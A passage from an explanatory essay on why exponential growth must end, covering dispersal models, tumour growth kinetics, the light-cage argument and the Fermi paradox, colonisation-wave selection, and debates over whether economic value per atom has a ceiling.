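If R grows as T^β, both sides of the equation match when β = 1/(μ − 2). For μ = 2.5, the radius grows as the square of time and the area as the fourth power of time. For μ below 2, the radius grows faster than any power of time. At μ = 1.5, the logarithm of the radius grows as t^0.19, whereas under exponential growth it would grow in proportion to t.

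Earlier calculations had predicted exponential growth for every jump distribution of this type. They treated the population as a continuous fluid, so a billionth of an organism could arrive at a distant place at once and begin to multiply. Real organisms come in whole numbers, and most distant places receive none for a long time. Hallatschek and Fisher simulated jumps on a line and on a flat grid, and the results matched their formulas. Sourav Chatterjee and Partha Dey independently proved bounds in every dimension for cases where the radius grows faster than linearly.

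The final pattern can take an extremely long time to appear. For μ = 1.8 on a flat surface, it would appear only after the population had outgrown the Earth many times over. A short record of a real invasion may therefore give little evidence of which row of the table applies.

In this model, jumps of any length take no time. If there is a top speed, a front whose radius grows faster than linearly must eventually reach it. Suppose the radius grows as the square of time and the front moves at 1% of light speed after 1,000 years. Its speed rises in proportion to time, so it would reach the speed of light after 100,000 years. From then on the radius could grow only linearly. Space settlers who choose their destinations freely, near or far, come closest to the last row of the table. They could keep growing exponentially until travel time prevented it, as the crossing times in the earlier sections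 assume.

Jumps also don't help species whose members need others nearby. Isolated individuals may find no mates or be unable to defend themselves, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. In *Evolution arrests invasions of cooperative populations* (2015), organisms that land too far ahead of the front die out before founding a colony, and long jumps therefore do not speed up the front. A human settlement that depends on supplies from home would be in a similar position, unlike a probe that can copy itself alone.

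### Muskrats, cell colonies and tumours

People introduced the muskrat, a North American rodent, to central Europe in 1905. Young muskrats set off in random directions before they settle and breed, much as the diffusion model assumes. In 1951 the ecologist John Skellam plotted the square root of the area they occupied against time. The points lay close to a straight line, as they should if the radius grows linearly. If the area had grown exponentially, the plot would have curved upwards. Newman and Sagan call the diffusion model's success with muskrats remarkable, but point out that Skellam corrected for population growth only afterwards.

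The Black Death spread in a similar way. In 1974 the physicist J. V. Noble added infection and death to the diffusion equation and found that the disease should cross Europe as a wave. His results seemed to fit what historians know of its advance from 1347 onwards. Modern epidemics spread differently because infected people travel by air. Hallatschek and Fisher had these epidemics in mind when they studied long jumps.

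Bacteria on a dish compete mainly for food, which reaches the cells at the colony's edge first. Once food runs short in the middle, the colony's radius typically grows at a constant rate. Position then matters as much as fitness, because a cell behind the edge leaves few descendants. *Mechanical interactions in bacterial colonies and the surfing probability of beneficial mutations* finds that the chance of a useful mutation being carried along by the advancing edge depends on how rough that edge is, over lengths of about 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres.

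The most detailed measurements come from cancer research. For *The Universal Dynamics of Tumor Growth* (2003), Brú, Albertos and colleagues grew colonies from 15 lines of human and animal cells, each starting from a clone of four to eight cells. They photographed the colonies every 24 hours, in some cases for more than 1,400 hours. Most colonies first grew exponentially, for 200 hours on average, but the radius of every colony eventually grew at a constant rate. The slowest, from a human bone cancer, advanced by 0.94 thousandths of a millimetre an hour, and the fastest by 11.5, or about eight millimetres a month.

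The fastest line was made up of ordinary mink lung cells. Several other lines were also non-cancerous, so linear growth was not limited to tumours.

Staining showed where cells were dividing. In a colon cancer colony that was still growing exponentially after 260 hours, the outer fifth of the area already held 47% of the dividing cells. In a section of a human colon tumour, the outer fifth held 80% and the inner half only 6%.

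Brú and colleagues also examined the borders of 16 types of tumour removed from patients and animals. Each sample showed a tumour at a single moment, so they could not measure how fast it had grown. They instead inferred linear growth from the concentration of dividing cells at the border. The inference holds only if the dividing layer keeps the same thickness and its cells keep dividing at the same rate, which a single sample cannot show.

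*Dynamics of Tumour Growth* (Laird, 1964) surveyed earlier measurements of tumours and found exponential growth only rarely and for short periods. Nearly all the tumours that researchers had followed through at least a hundredfold increase grew more and more slowly. In many cases, the diameter increased almost linearly with time. Laird credited W. V. Mayneord with the 1932 explanation that only a thin layer at the surface was growing. According to Brú and colleagues, a breast tumour can take more than a hundred times as long to double as its cells take to divide. Doctors had usually attributed this to cells dying or lacking nutrients.

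The dispute over the 2003 paper concerned its larger claims. Brú and colleagues held that all tumours and colonies grow by the same physical process as certain crystals, in which newly arrived atoms move along the surface before they settle. They concluded that tumour cells compete for space rather than food. Buceta and Galeano challenged the paper in the same journal with *Comments on the Article "The Universal Dynamics of Tumor Growth"* (2005), and Brú answered in *Reply to comments by Buceta and Galeano* (2005).

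Michael Block, Eckehard Schöll and Dirk Drasdo simulated colonies of up to about 100,000 cells in *Classifying the expansion kinetics and critical surface dynamics of growing cell populations*. Their colonies also switched from exponential to linear expansion once the cells inside could no longer divide. But the edges were much less rough on large scales than the crystal theory predicts. The exponent describing how roughness increases with the length of border examined was 1/2, whereas Brú and colleagues had measured 3/2. The simulations therefore support the change from exponential to linear growth, even though they contradict the crystal theory.

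Whether growth follows a universal law was still an open question in 2022, when *Epithelial Tissue Growth Dynamics: Universal or Not?* appeared. Tumours in patients may not follow one law, because they evolve and doctors treat them. *Growth exponents reflect evolutionary processes and treatment response in brain metastases* (Ocaña-Tienda, Pérez-Beteta and colleagues, 2023) links differences in how these tumours grow to both causes. A tumour can also grow its own blood vessels or send cells to other organs, which gives it new edges from which to grow.

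## Does the limit keep civilisations from settling the galaxy?

The speed of light stops a civilisation from growing exponentially for ever, but not from settling the galaxy, which needs no constant rate of growth. Several writers have used the limit to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Their explanation works only if new settlements stop when exponential growth does.

### The light cage

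Suppose that a population fills a ball of radius R at constant density and grows by a fraction r each year. The ball's volume V must then grow at the same rate. Because V is proportional to R³, its relative growth rate is three times that of the radius:

V′/V = 3R′/R = r

Here a prime marks the change per year. The edge has to move at a speed of rR/3, which rises as the ball gets bigger. It reaches the speed of light, c, when

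R = 3c/r

The engineer Colin McInnes named this radius the light cage in 2002. To keep the density constant, people inside the ball would also have to move outwards, with those halfway to the edge moving at half the edge's speed.

Von Hoerner had already done the calculation in 1975, for a civilisation that grows by 2% a year and can travel at almost the speed of light. It reaches the limit at a radius of 150 light years, which he called "amazingly small". He estimated that there are 30,000 habitable planets within that radius. At 2% a year, the population multiplies 30,000-fold in about 500 years, so by then all those planets would be as crowded as the first one was when emigration began.

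His count of planets is too high. A ball of that size has a volume of about 520,000 cubic parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light years). At his figure of 0.06 stars per cubic parsec, it holds about 31,000 stars, but he used 500,000. If 6% of stars have a habitable planet, as he assumed, the cage contains about 1,900 of them, and the population fills them in about 380 years. Although his star count was about 16 times too high, correcting it changes the answer by little more than a century.

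Building at home would postpone the limit for longer than emigrating would. Von Hoerner also considered Freeman Dyson's idea of taking Jupiter apart to make a shell around the Sun. The shell would have 560 million times the surface area of the Earth, and a population growing by 2% a year would fill it in 1,000 years.

McInnes assumed growth of 1% a year and a population that starts in a ball the size of the Earth. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) reports that his light cage has a radius of 300 light years and that the population reaches it after 8,000 years. The lower growth rate explains part of the difference from von Hoerner's 500 years, but most of it comes from the starting density. Von Hoerner counted people per habitable planet, with light years of empty space in between, whereas McInnes required every cubic kilometre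 inside the cage to hold as many people as an average cubic kilometre of the Earth.

| Growth rate | Radius of light cage | Time to reach it, people only on habitable planets | Time to reach it, all space as crowded as the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 150 light years | 500 years | 3,900 years |
| 1% a year | 300 light years | 1,200 years | 8,000 years |

The shorter times are the realistic ones. If McInnes's population started from today's 8 billion people, it would weigh tens of billions of times as much as all the stars in the cage by the time it reached the edge.

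Human population growth has slowed since von Hoerner wrote. In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*, Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) repeated his calculation with growth rates of 0.87% to 1.23% a year and newer estimates of how many stars have Earth-like planets. The cage then has a radius of about 230 to 330 light years and contains around 100,000 such worlds, which people would fill between the years 2900 and 3400. They also started from projections for the year 2100, with growth rates between −0.1% and 2%, which gave dates from about 2500 to never. In most of the projections they consider reasonable, the limit is some 10,000 years away, and people could settle about ten million worlds first.

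All these figures assume a front that can move at light speed. Wiley, an astronomer, tried 5% of light speed, assuming that ships fly at 10% and that each colony needs a few decades before it can launch its own. At 1% growth, the cage shrinks to 15 light years, though McInnes's dense population still takes 7,000 years to reach it. Only 52 stars lie that close, and ships could fly to all of them directly from the Earth. If 6% had a habitable planet, settlers would find about three. A population growing by 1% a year would fill three more Earths in 140 years, while a ship at 10% of light speed would take 150 years to travel 15 light years.

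Emigrants would also have to leave as fast as the population grew. Von Hoerner calculated that this would have meant sending 200,000 people into space every day in 1972. If emigration is slower than that growth, the home planet fills up however much room is left elsewhere. The light cage is therefore an upper limit on exponential growth, which may stop before reaching it.

### The sustainability solution

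The Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars and is over ten billion years old. If even one earlier civilisation had spread through it at a modest speed, its settlers or machines should have reached the Solar System long ago. Their apparent absence is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked where everybody was. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart concluded that no other spacefaring species exists in the galaxy.

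Von Hoerner suspected that the need to stop growing might be part of the answer. He thought civilisations that survived overcrowding and the danger of nuclear war might have become so stable that they stagnated. McInnes treated the light cage itself as the cause. In his model, the population keeps growing after the edge reaches light speed, so the density rises until society collapses, perhaps with too few resources left for a second attempt. A civilisation can avoid this only by switching to logistic growth in time. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, took the argument to mean that settlement of the galaxy stops in either case.

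In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum suggested a more general version, in which we see no aliens because intelligent civilisations cannot sustain exponential or similarly fast growth. On their account, fast-growing civilisations collapse, while slow-growing ones last but may not have crossed the galaxy yet. This version does not need the light cage, because a civilisation could run short of resources on its first planet. Marquit (2009), in *Galactic Colonization Limited By The Inability To Expand Exponentially*, gives the underlying reasoning: consumption cannot keep growing faster than the production of resources, and the Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate.

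As evidence, Haqq-Misra and Baum pointed to human societies that grew slowly and were no less intelligent for it, such as the Kung San of the Kalahari Desert. They also noted that world population growth is slowing. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) builds on their point about history. It argues that the Fermi paradox relies on a picture of the human past as a series of colonial expansions, and that this picture does not fit most of the societies that have existed.

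Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that a slow-growing civilisation could settle other worlds, and that a fast-growing one could fill the galaxy before it collapsed.

The limit does count against a common assumption about alien technology. Haqq-Misra (2024) notes in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* that people who plan searches for such technology often assume continuous exponential growth across the galaxy. They follow the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the power of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that if human energy use kept growing by 2.6% a year, it would match the output of a star by 3140 and that of the galaxy by 4030. Reaching the galaxy's output by 4030 is impossible, since nothing that leaves the Earth now can be more than about 2,000 light years away by then. But the speed of light does not prevent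 people from reaching the same total much later.

### Filling the galaxy without exponential growth

After the settlement front reaches its top speed, the number of settled stars keeps rising, first as the cube of time and later roughly as the square. At light speed, the front would cross the disc in 100,000 years. By then, the number of settled stars would be growing by only about 0.002% a year, but settlers would have reached every part of the galaxy.

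A much slower front would still have had time to cross the disc. Crossing it in ten billion years requires an average speed of only ten light years per million years, or about three kilometres a second. The front in Newman and Sagan's diffusion model moves at four light years per million years, so it would take 25 billion years.

Wright and colleagues object that such models treat the stars as stationary. Over millions of years, stars drift past one another, and a slow civilisation drifts with them. To find the longest time settlement could take, the researchers imagined a civilisation whose technology never improves. Its ships travel up to 33 light years at 30 kilometres a second, about as fast as the Earth orbits the Sun. Each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years.

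A voyage takes roughly 100,000 years, and each colony launches about ten ships in that time. The stars move about as fast as the ships, so a colony that has settled its neighbours gains new ones. The colonies spread like one gas mixing into another. The galaxy's rotation pulls them further apart, because stars at different distances from the centre take different times to orbit it. Wright and colleagues conclude that the colonies would fill the galaxy in 100 million to a billion years.

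| How settlers spread | Time to fill or cross the galaxy |
|---|---|
| Front at light speed | 100,000 years |
| Front at 5% of light speed | 2 million years |
| Ships at 30 kilometres a second, drifting stars | 100 million to 1 billion years |
| Newman and Sagan's slow front, fixed stars | 25 billion years |
| Age of the galaxy, for comparison | More than 10 billion years |

In the scenario with slow ships, exponential growth would end almost at once if the stars did not drift. If each colony founds ten more every 100,000 years, the number of colonies grows by about 0.0024% a year. At that rate, the formula for the cage gives a radius of only 12 light years when the ships' speed replaces the speed of light. The colonies would spread beyond that radius very early and still settle the galaxy. The website Centauri Dreams also concludes from a 2021 paper by Wright and others that even very slow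 ships will fill a galaxy.

McInnes recognised this difficulty. According to Wiley, he described a civilisation that grows exponentially at its frontier but keeps its population steady wherever resources run short, and showed that it could fill the galaxy in a few million years. He doubted that it would keep expanding, and cited a 1998 model by Geoffrey Landis. In that model, each new colony has about five neighbouring systems within reach and a one-in-three chance of being a colony that founds others. Colonies that want to expand can end up trapped, surrounded by colonies that don't.

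When Wiley let colonies in the model die after 20 time steps, gaps opened in the shell and the expansion continued through them. When he instead gave each colony a 1% chance per step of changing its attitude, some colonies in the shell began sending out ships. Given enough time, any chance of such a change was enough for settlers to reach every site. The shell blocks expansion permanently only if every society in it lasts as long as the galaxy and never changes its attitude to settlement.

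### Would a collapse spread?

If slower growth does not stop settlement, a collapse would have to stop it. The mathematics does not require a collapse, because the growth rate can fall when fewer people are born or when more die. Wright and colleagues add that countless civilisations have collapsed on Earth without permanently checking the growth of the human population.

Distance makes a general collapse even less likely. McInnes's model treats the settled region as one society with a shared economy. But overcrowded worlds near the centre could burden the frontier only by sending people there, and to sustain that burden they would have to build starships at an exponentially rising rate. Wiley estimates that a fusion ship carrying 200 colonists would need a rare form of helium that might take 20 years to collect from Jupiter's atmosphere. If a system launches one such ship every 20 years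 and has four settled neighbours, each neighbour receives 50 people on average in that time. He admits that this is a rough figure and that advanced civilisations might do better. Even a thousand times as many migrants would be a small burden on a planet of billions, and their departure would not relieve the crowding at home.

Each colony's survival would therefore depend little on whether the others survive, which makes the whole group safer as it spreads. If each of 100 colonies independently has a 90% chance of dying out before it founds another, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

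Civilisations could also settle other worlds without population pressure. Wright and colleagues point out that Europeans first crossed the Atlantic in small groups, for social and political reasons, once ships could make the voyage, and not because Europe was full. In the slow-ship scenario, a colony needs a reason to launch a ship only once in 10,000 years. Worlds that kept their populations constant would help settlement spread, because they would last longer and could launch more ships.

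Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the common mistake of applying an explanation that suits one culture to every culture in the galaxy. Hart had made the point by imagining a custom that might explain why the inhabitants of a planet orbiting Vega did not visit the Earth in 600,000 BC. It would not explain why they also stayed away a thousand years later, or why nobody came from Sirius or Procyon.

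Defenders of the sustainability solution can reply that the collapse comes before a civilisation has any colonies. Wiley accepts that this reply would work if practically every civilisation collapsed that early. Mullan and Haqq-Misra suggest that the heat given off by all energy use could be a cause. If human energy use grows by 2.6% a year and comes from sources other than sunlight, this heat alone would warm the Earth by 12°C by about 2290. They take that to be roughly the most warming that people could physically endure across the planet. Relying entirely on solar power would postpone the date to about 2330. A civilisation might have to stop increasing its energy use while still confined to one planet, and those that did so would be hard to detect from far away.

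This is the best reply available, because it does not depend on trouble spreading between the stars. But the heat limit applies only to energy used on a planet. A civilisation could build its industry in space, or hold its energy use steady and still launch an occasional ship. The Voyager probes already travel fast enough to cover the distance to the nearest stars in about 100,000 years. The reply works only if every civilisation fails or stays at home. That is easier to believe if there have been very few civilisations, but then their rarity, more than the limit, would explain why the galaxy appears unsettled.

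A civilisation that used most of a galaxy's starlight would give off that energy as infrared radiation. Searches with the WISE and Spitzer space telescopes found no such galaxy. Mullan and Haqq-Misra note that the sustainability solution predicts this result. The hypothesis that civilisations are extremely rare predicts it too, so the searches do not show which explanation is correct.

### Would settlers restrain themselves?

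The human population seems able to stop growing without a collapse. It is now growing by less than 1% a year, under half its peak rate in the 1960s, mainly because women are having fewer children. Mullan and Haqq-Misra reviewed population models, including some from the United Nations in 2017, which generally predicted a peak of 10 to 20 billion people around 2050 to 2100 or later. In 2024 the United Nations projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slow decline.

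Wiley treats this slowdown as an objection to the sustainability solution. If humanity can level off before it travels to the stars, other civilisations can too, and they would then survive to spread. He also uses the example of the Kung San against that solution. They show that a slow-growing society can last, but fast-expanding Western societies settled much of the planet, often at the expense of peoples like them.

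Some groups can also keep growing while the average falls. Mullan and Haqq-Misra warn that "renegade" populations with slightly higher growth rates can invalidate a forecast within a few generations. If one person in a thousand belonged to a group that grew by 1% a year, and the rest of the population stayed constant, the group would equal everyone else in number after about 690 years. This assumes that the group's children keep its customs, which they often don't. The group would also soon run out of room on a full planet, though not at a frontier.

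The anthropologist Finney wrote in *Exponential Expansion* (1985) that no human migration had ever gone unchecked. A single canoe-load of Polynesians may have settled Hawaii, and within about 12 centuries they had more than 300,000 descendants. But by the time Captain Cook reached the islands in 1778, the Hawaiians no longer seemed to make long voyages. China sent the world's largest fleets as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1435, then abandoned the expeditions. By 1500, building a seagoing ship with more than two masts was punishable by death there.

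Finney concluded that expansion requires the wish to expand as well as the technology. He declined to predict how far people might spread. But he also saw that settlement of the galaxy can continue even if some groups stop, as long as one group keeps founding colonies and at least one of those colonies does the same. European sailors, for example, kept exploring after China stopped.

Whether such persistent groups exist may depend on what kind of people survive. In 1984 the astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued that natural selection would favour restraint. He thought civilisations that failed to overcome their drive for material growth would destroy themselves, and the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual" ones. Sagan and Newman similarly expected aggressive societies to destroy themselves once they had weapons powerful enough to do so.

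The economist Robin Hanson argued that selection works the other way at a frontier. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, describes colonists who launch "seeds", which could be ships or probes, towards "oases", such as stars with useful resources. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. The reasoning has five steps:

1. A colony's resources grow while it stays at an oasis, so the longer it waits, the more seeds it can launch.
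2. Many seeds fail on the way. If one in A survives, a colony that launches N seeds founds N/A new colonies on average.
3. If the colony waits for a time s and its seeds fly a distance x at speed v, a generation takes T = s + x/v. Its descendants advance at an average speed of x/T.
4. Suppose that each colony at the leading edge founds more than one new colony on average. Some colonies could then launch earlier with fewer seeds, still replace themselves, and pull ahead. Their descendants would become the new leading edge.
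5. This continues until colonies at the edge move on as fast as they can while founding just one successor each on average.

For example, suppose that a new colony has the resources for one seed and doubles them every year. Its seeds fly ten light years at half the speed of light, and one in 1,000 survives. A colony that waits ten years can launch about 1,000 seeds and found one successor, so its descendants advance ten light years every 30 years. A colony that waits 20 years can launch about a million seeds and found 1,000 successors, but its descendants advance ten light years every 40 years. After 1,200 years, the colonists who wait ten years at each stop are 400 light years from home, and those who wait 20 are 300. The slower colonists may find the best places already taken wherever they arrive.

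Colonists at the edge would also put enormous resources into sturdier seeds. Suppose one plain seed in a trillion survives a trip. If a sturdier seed faced half the risk on every stretch of the journey, one in a million would survive, so it would be worth using up to a million times as many resources to make each one.

Hanson's model assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that colonies make their own decisions, and that the wave travels far enough for selection to take effect. It leaves out improvements in technology and differences in the cost of defending an oasis. It also assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of places no one has reached, since otherwise colonists would not have to race. Hanson says these assumptions are commonly considered but are not the only reasonable ones.

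Selection cannot restore exponential growth. In Hanson's model, the settlement front moves at a constant speed, slower than the seeds themselves, so the settled volume grows at most as the cube of time. While a colony's resources are still growing quickly, waiting is better than leaving, so the first colonists should not set out in earnest until growth at home has begun to slow. In the sustainability solution, by contrast, slower growth is a reason why civilisations have not spread across the galaxy.

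Hanson's own answer to the Fermi paradox was that colonists who fall behind the edge of the colonisation wave still want to catch up, so they take what they can use quickly and leave the rest. He compared the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and spares the thick trunks. A wave could therefore have passed the Solar System long ago and left most nearby starlight unused. If so, astronomers should eventually find a zone of fresh activity far away, a shortage of resources that allow rapid growth, and perhaps some debris.

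This part of the model is less convincing than its account of the edge. Hanson acknowledges that slower waves might follow the first and use what it left. A second wave moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would cover less than half the volume, but that half could still include the Solar System. Over billions of years, selection among the colonists left behind should favour those who can live on slow-growing resources, and they would be drawn to the untouched stars around us.

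The argument about the edge assumes much less. Expansion continues if even one colony sends out ships, so restraint has to hold in every colony that could. People behind the front could enforce restraint on settlers who have already left only by overtaking their ships, which have a head start and travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

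## Does the limit apply to wealth and value?

The proof applies to entities that each take up some space, and economic output is not such an entity. A better song takes up no more room than a worse one, and a phone now replaces a camera, a map and a shelf of records. Wealth might therefore keep growing exponentially even when the number of people and machines no longer can.

Extending the limit to wealth takes one more premise. Let M be the mass of all the matter that an economy uses, and q the value that people get from each kilogram in a year. Yearly output is then

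Y = qM

Because of the speed of light, the amount of matter we can use, M, can grow no faster than t³ in the long run. If the value produced per unit of matter, q, has a ceiling, then total output, Y, can grow no faster than t³ either, and exponential economic growth must end. But if q can rise by 2% a year for ever, so can output, even with no new matter. The argument that economic growth must end therefore needs an extra premise, that a given amount of matter can yield only a limited amount of value.

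Robin Hanson has defended this premise, but he once doubted it. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a 2009 LessWrong forum post, quotes his earlier remark, "I know of no law limiting economic value per atom".

### Economies per atom

In *Limits To Growth*, a September 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that growth at familiar rates could not last another ten thousand years. People would eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms, and the speed of light would limit the supply of new ones. If the world economy kept doubling every 15 years, it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. The galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Each atom would have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, or one person 10¹⁴⁰ times as rich, or some mixture of the two.

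Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, repeated the calculation with slower growth in *This Can't Go On* (2021). At 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Karnofsky puts the number of atoms in the galaxy at 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ at most, so each would have to support about six economies as large as today's. Nobody could have crossed the galaxy by then, and if people could use only the stars within reach, each atom there would have to support an economy as large as today's after about 7,700 years.

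The ceiling on value per atom has little effect on when growth must end because, like the footprint, it affects the date only through its logarithm. If an atom could yield a billion times more value, growth at 2% a year could last about 1,050 years longer. Even with a ceiling of 10¹⁰⁰ world economies per atom, growth at that rate would end within 20,000 years.

Sandberg and Manheim supposed that humanity invests everything it has, which they valued at $50 quadrillion, and turns the entire mass of the galaxy into something valuable within 100,000 years. The table shows the average yearly return.

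| What the galaxy's mass becomes | Average return per year |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, at a recent market price | 0.075% |
| 4 × 10⁴⁰ people, each producing $1 million a year | 0.08% |
| The same people, each producing as much as today's world economy | 0.1% |
| The same people, each producing 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year | 0.3% |
| As in the row above, but within 60,000 years | About 0.5% |

The starting sum appears to be ten times too high, since an income of $100 trillion a year, discounted at 2%, is worth $5 quadrillion. Correcting it raises the returns over 100,000 years by only about 0.002 percentage points.

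These low averages are compatible with a long period of fast growth. A return of 0.08% a year over 100,000 years multiplies an investment by the same factor as 2% a year for about 4,000 years, followed by no growth. Sandberg and Manheim conclude that economic growth can be at most polynomial in the long term, because the supply of matter grows at most as t³. But every row of the table assumes a limit on what a kilogram of plutonium or a person can be worth. The calculation shows how tightly such a limit would restrict average growth, but doesn't establish that the limit exists.

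### Virtual riches

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, rejected the premise on the website Econlib (2009), writing that economics is about "value, not matter". He expected working virtual reality within a century, and asked why growth of 1% or even 10% a year could not then continue for ever in simulations, where everyone could preside over a utopia. He thought a shortage of computing power would not matter much, because few people would care whether the simulation was accurate at the microscopic level.

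Hanson's figure of 10¹⁴⁰ was part of his reply. He asked how good a life would have to be for someone to count as 10¹⁴⁰ times richer than a person at subsistence, the lowest income on which people can live and raise children. Suppose that the satisfaction people get from income rises as its square root. A person at subsistence could then choose between two offers:

- A certain rise to today's average income, which Hanson put at twenty times subsistence.
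- A roll of 69 ten-sided dice, which brings the 10¹⁴⁰-fold income if every die shows a one and changes nothing otherwise.

The person should prefer the dice. Hanson thought no experience could be good enough to justify that choice, at least for human beings.

The example depends heavily on the square root. Economists often assume instead that satisfaction rises as the logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The person would then want a chance of about 1 in 108 before giving up the certain rise, which is not absurd. On this assumption, Caplan's endless exponential growth in income would still be possible, but it would add only a constant amount of satisfaction each year.

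In a second post, *Robin's Atoms*, Caplan imagined a universe that contains one person and one excellent virtual reality machine. Inside the machine, anything the person thinks of happens. Caplan asked why, if this person finds virtual goods as satisfying as real ones, we shouldn't call his standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson replied that if the person wouldn't give up half his income for an arbitrarily small chance of this experience, it has only finite value to him. One of Caplan's readers added that even an endless series of satisfied wishes can have a finite total value. If each wish is worth half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed twice the value of the first.

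In a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky tried to make his assumptions as generous as possible. He supposed that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. He then imagined a galaxy in which every atom was a person having a "perfect year" made up entirely of such seconds. By his figures, 2% growth would reach that level after 9,150 years. He counted ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this makes the date only a little over a century earlier. After another 1,200 years of growth, each atom's year would have to be worth about 20 billion perfect years.

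These examples all depend on what humans can enjoy. In *The Age of Em*, as quoted by Business Insider, Hanson wrote that such growth seems physically impossible "at least for value gains of human-like psychologies". Minds designed differently might value some experience far more highly. Karnofsky accepts this possibility and says he wasn't offering a mathematical proof. But he expects that anyone who understood value well enough to redesign minds would soon get close to the best possible arrangement of matter. That would produce a burst of growth rather than a steady 2% for thousands of years.

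Caplan is therefore right that nobody can infer the size of an economy from its number of atoms. But he gives no reason to expect q to rise forever, and the premise seems safe for creatures like us.

### What finite information does and does not prove

In a 2009 comment on Hanson's post, Toby Ord explained why a limit on the number of physical states would not settle how much value a region can hold. If a finite region with finite energy can be in only finitely many distinguishable states, one of them must be the best. But we would still not know how good that state is, or how quickly the best state improves as the region grows. Ord also noted that the finite number of states is a conjecture, and that some arrangement of matter might have infinite value. A reader later quoted his comment in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *This Can't Go On*.

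A footnote by Sandberg and Manheim shows how much growth Ord's objection would allow. They estimate that the galaxy could store at most 10¹³⁴ bits. The number of possible states is then 2 to the power of 10¹³⁴, which has about 3 × 10¹³³ digits. By comparison, 2% growth for 100,000 years multiplies output by a number with only about 860 digits. If value could rise as high as the number of states, 2% growth could continue for more than 10¹³⁵ years.

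In static space, such a ceiling would never stop exponential growth. Under the holographic bound, the information that a region can hold grows at least as fast as t², and so does the number of digits in the count of states. Exponential growth adds digits only in proportion to t, so it would fall further and further below the ceiling.

Sandberg and Manheim reply that hardly any conception of value consists of storing enormous numbers. They mention one exception, an AI whose only aim is to hold the largest possible number in its memory. The reply is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about what is worth having, not on the physics of information. A memory twice as large can hold twice as many books, but nobody would pay for it in proportion to the far larger number of states it could be in.

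They have a better answer to the suggestion of infinite value. Someone who would give up any number of blueberries for one banana seems to value the banana infinitely more than a blueberry. But the galaxy has enough mass for fewer than 10⁴⁶ blueberries, so valuing the banana at 10⁴⁶ blueberries would lead to the same choices. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, finite numbers can represent any consistent ranking of them. This argument shows that value is finite, but not that it is small enough to stop growth on any useful timescale.

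The forum reader who quoted Ord suggested that consciousness might have economies of scale. A mind with a million times as much computing power as a human brain might have much more than a million times the welfare. The value per kilogram would then rise as minds grew larger, with no fixed ceiling. Exponential growth in value might still have to end. For example, if a mind's value rose as the square of its mass, total value could grow as t⁶ when mass grew as t³, and every exponential eventually overtakes t⁶.

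The spatial argument therefore requires only that total value grow no faster than some fixed power of the matter, energy or information in use, which is a weaker premise than a strict ceiling on q. Ord's point is still a valid objection to the claim that physics alone establishes even this weaker premise.

### Growth without more energy

A more practical objection is that economies are already producing more from each unit of energy. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), puts this improvement at about 1% a year. Energy use has grown by roughly 2% a year, and together the two account for economic growth of about 3%. Economists call the separation of output from energy and material use decoupling. If it were complete, growth could continue after the supply of energy and materials had levelled off.

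Part of the improvement comes from more efficient machines, and their efficiency has limits. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90% of the energy they use into motion. LED lamps are about ten times as efficient as old-fashioned bulbs, and in theory white lamps could become only about three times more efficient still. The physicist Murphy also cites a study of Switzerland which found that much of its apparent decoupling came from moving industry abroad.

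Once physical growth stops, any further economic growth must come from activities that need few resources, such as counselling or trading art. Murphy assumes for the sake of argument that these activities make up half the economy at that point. If the economy then keeps growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century, the physical half shrinks to 5% of the total after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would become almost free. Murphy finds this absurd because everyone needs these things and nobody can produce more of them. If they were that cheap, one person could buy them all and then raise the price.

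By his argument, if people spend P a year on physical goods and this spending cannot fall below a share s of the economy, total output cannot exceed P/s. If physical goods start at half of the economy, a floor of one quarter lets output double, which takes 30 years at 2.3% annual growth. With a floor of 1%, output can grow fifty-fold, which takes about 170 years. Even a floor of one millionth would stop growth after about 570 years.

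Physical resources' share of the economy may have no floor. People need air more than anything they buy, but it costs nothing because there is plenty of it. Farming makes up only one or two percent of output in most rich countries, though everyone depends on it. A fixed supply of energy could also become very cheap if it exceeded what people wanted to use.

Murphy's case is stronger if people always find new uses for energy. Virtual worlds run on computers, so people who would pay more for a better virtual world would also pay more for the power to run it. A growing population would bid up the price of essentials too. Hanson's definition of income leads to the same difficulty. A person with 10¹⁴⁰ times a subsistence income could buy subsistence with 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of it, so essentials would have to cost practically nothing compared with everything else.

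*The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) makes a broader case against "green growth", arguing that the laws of thermodynamics rule out perfect recycling and that digital goods need more materials than people suppose. Both points are evidence against an economy that uses no energy or materials, but they do not limit how much someone might value what a fixed supply of energy can do.

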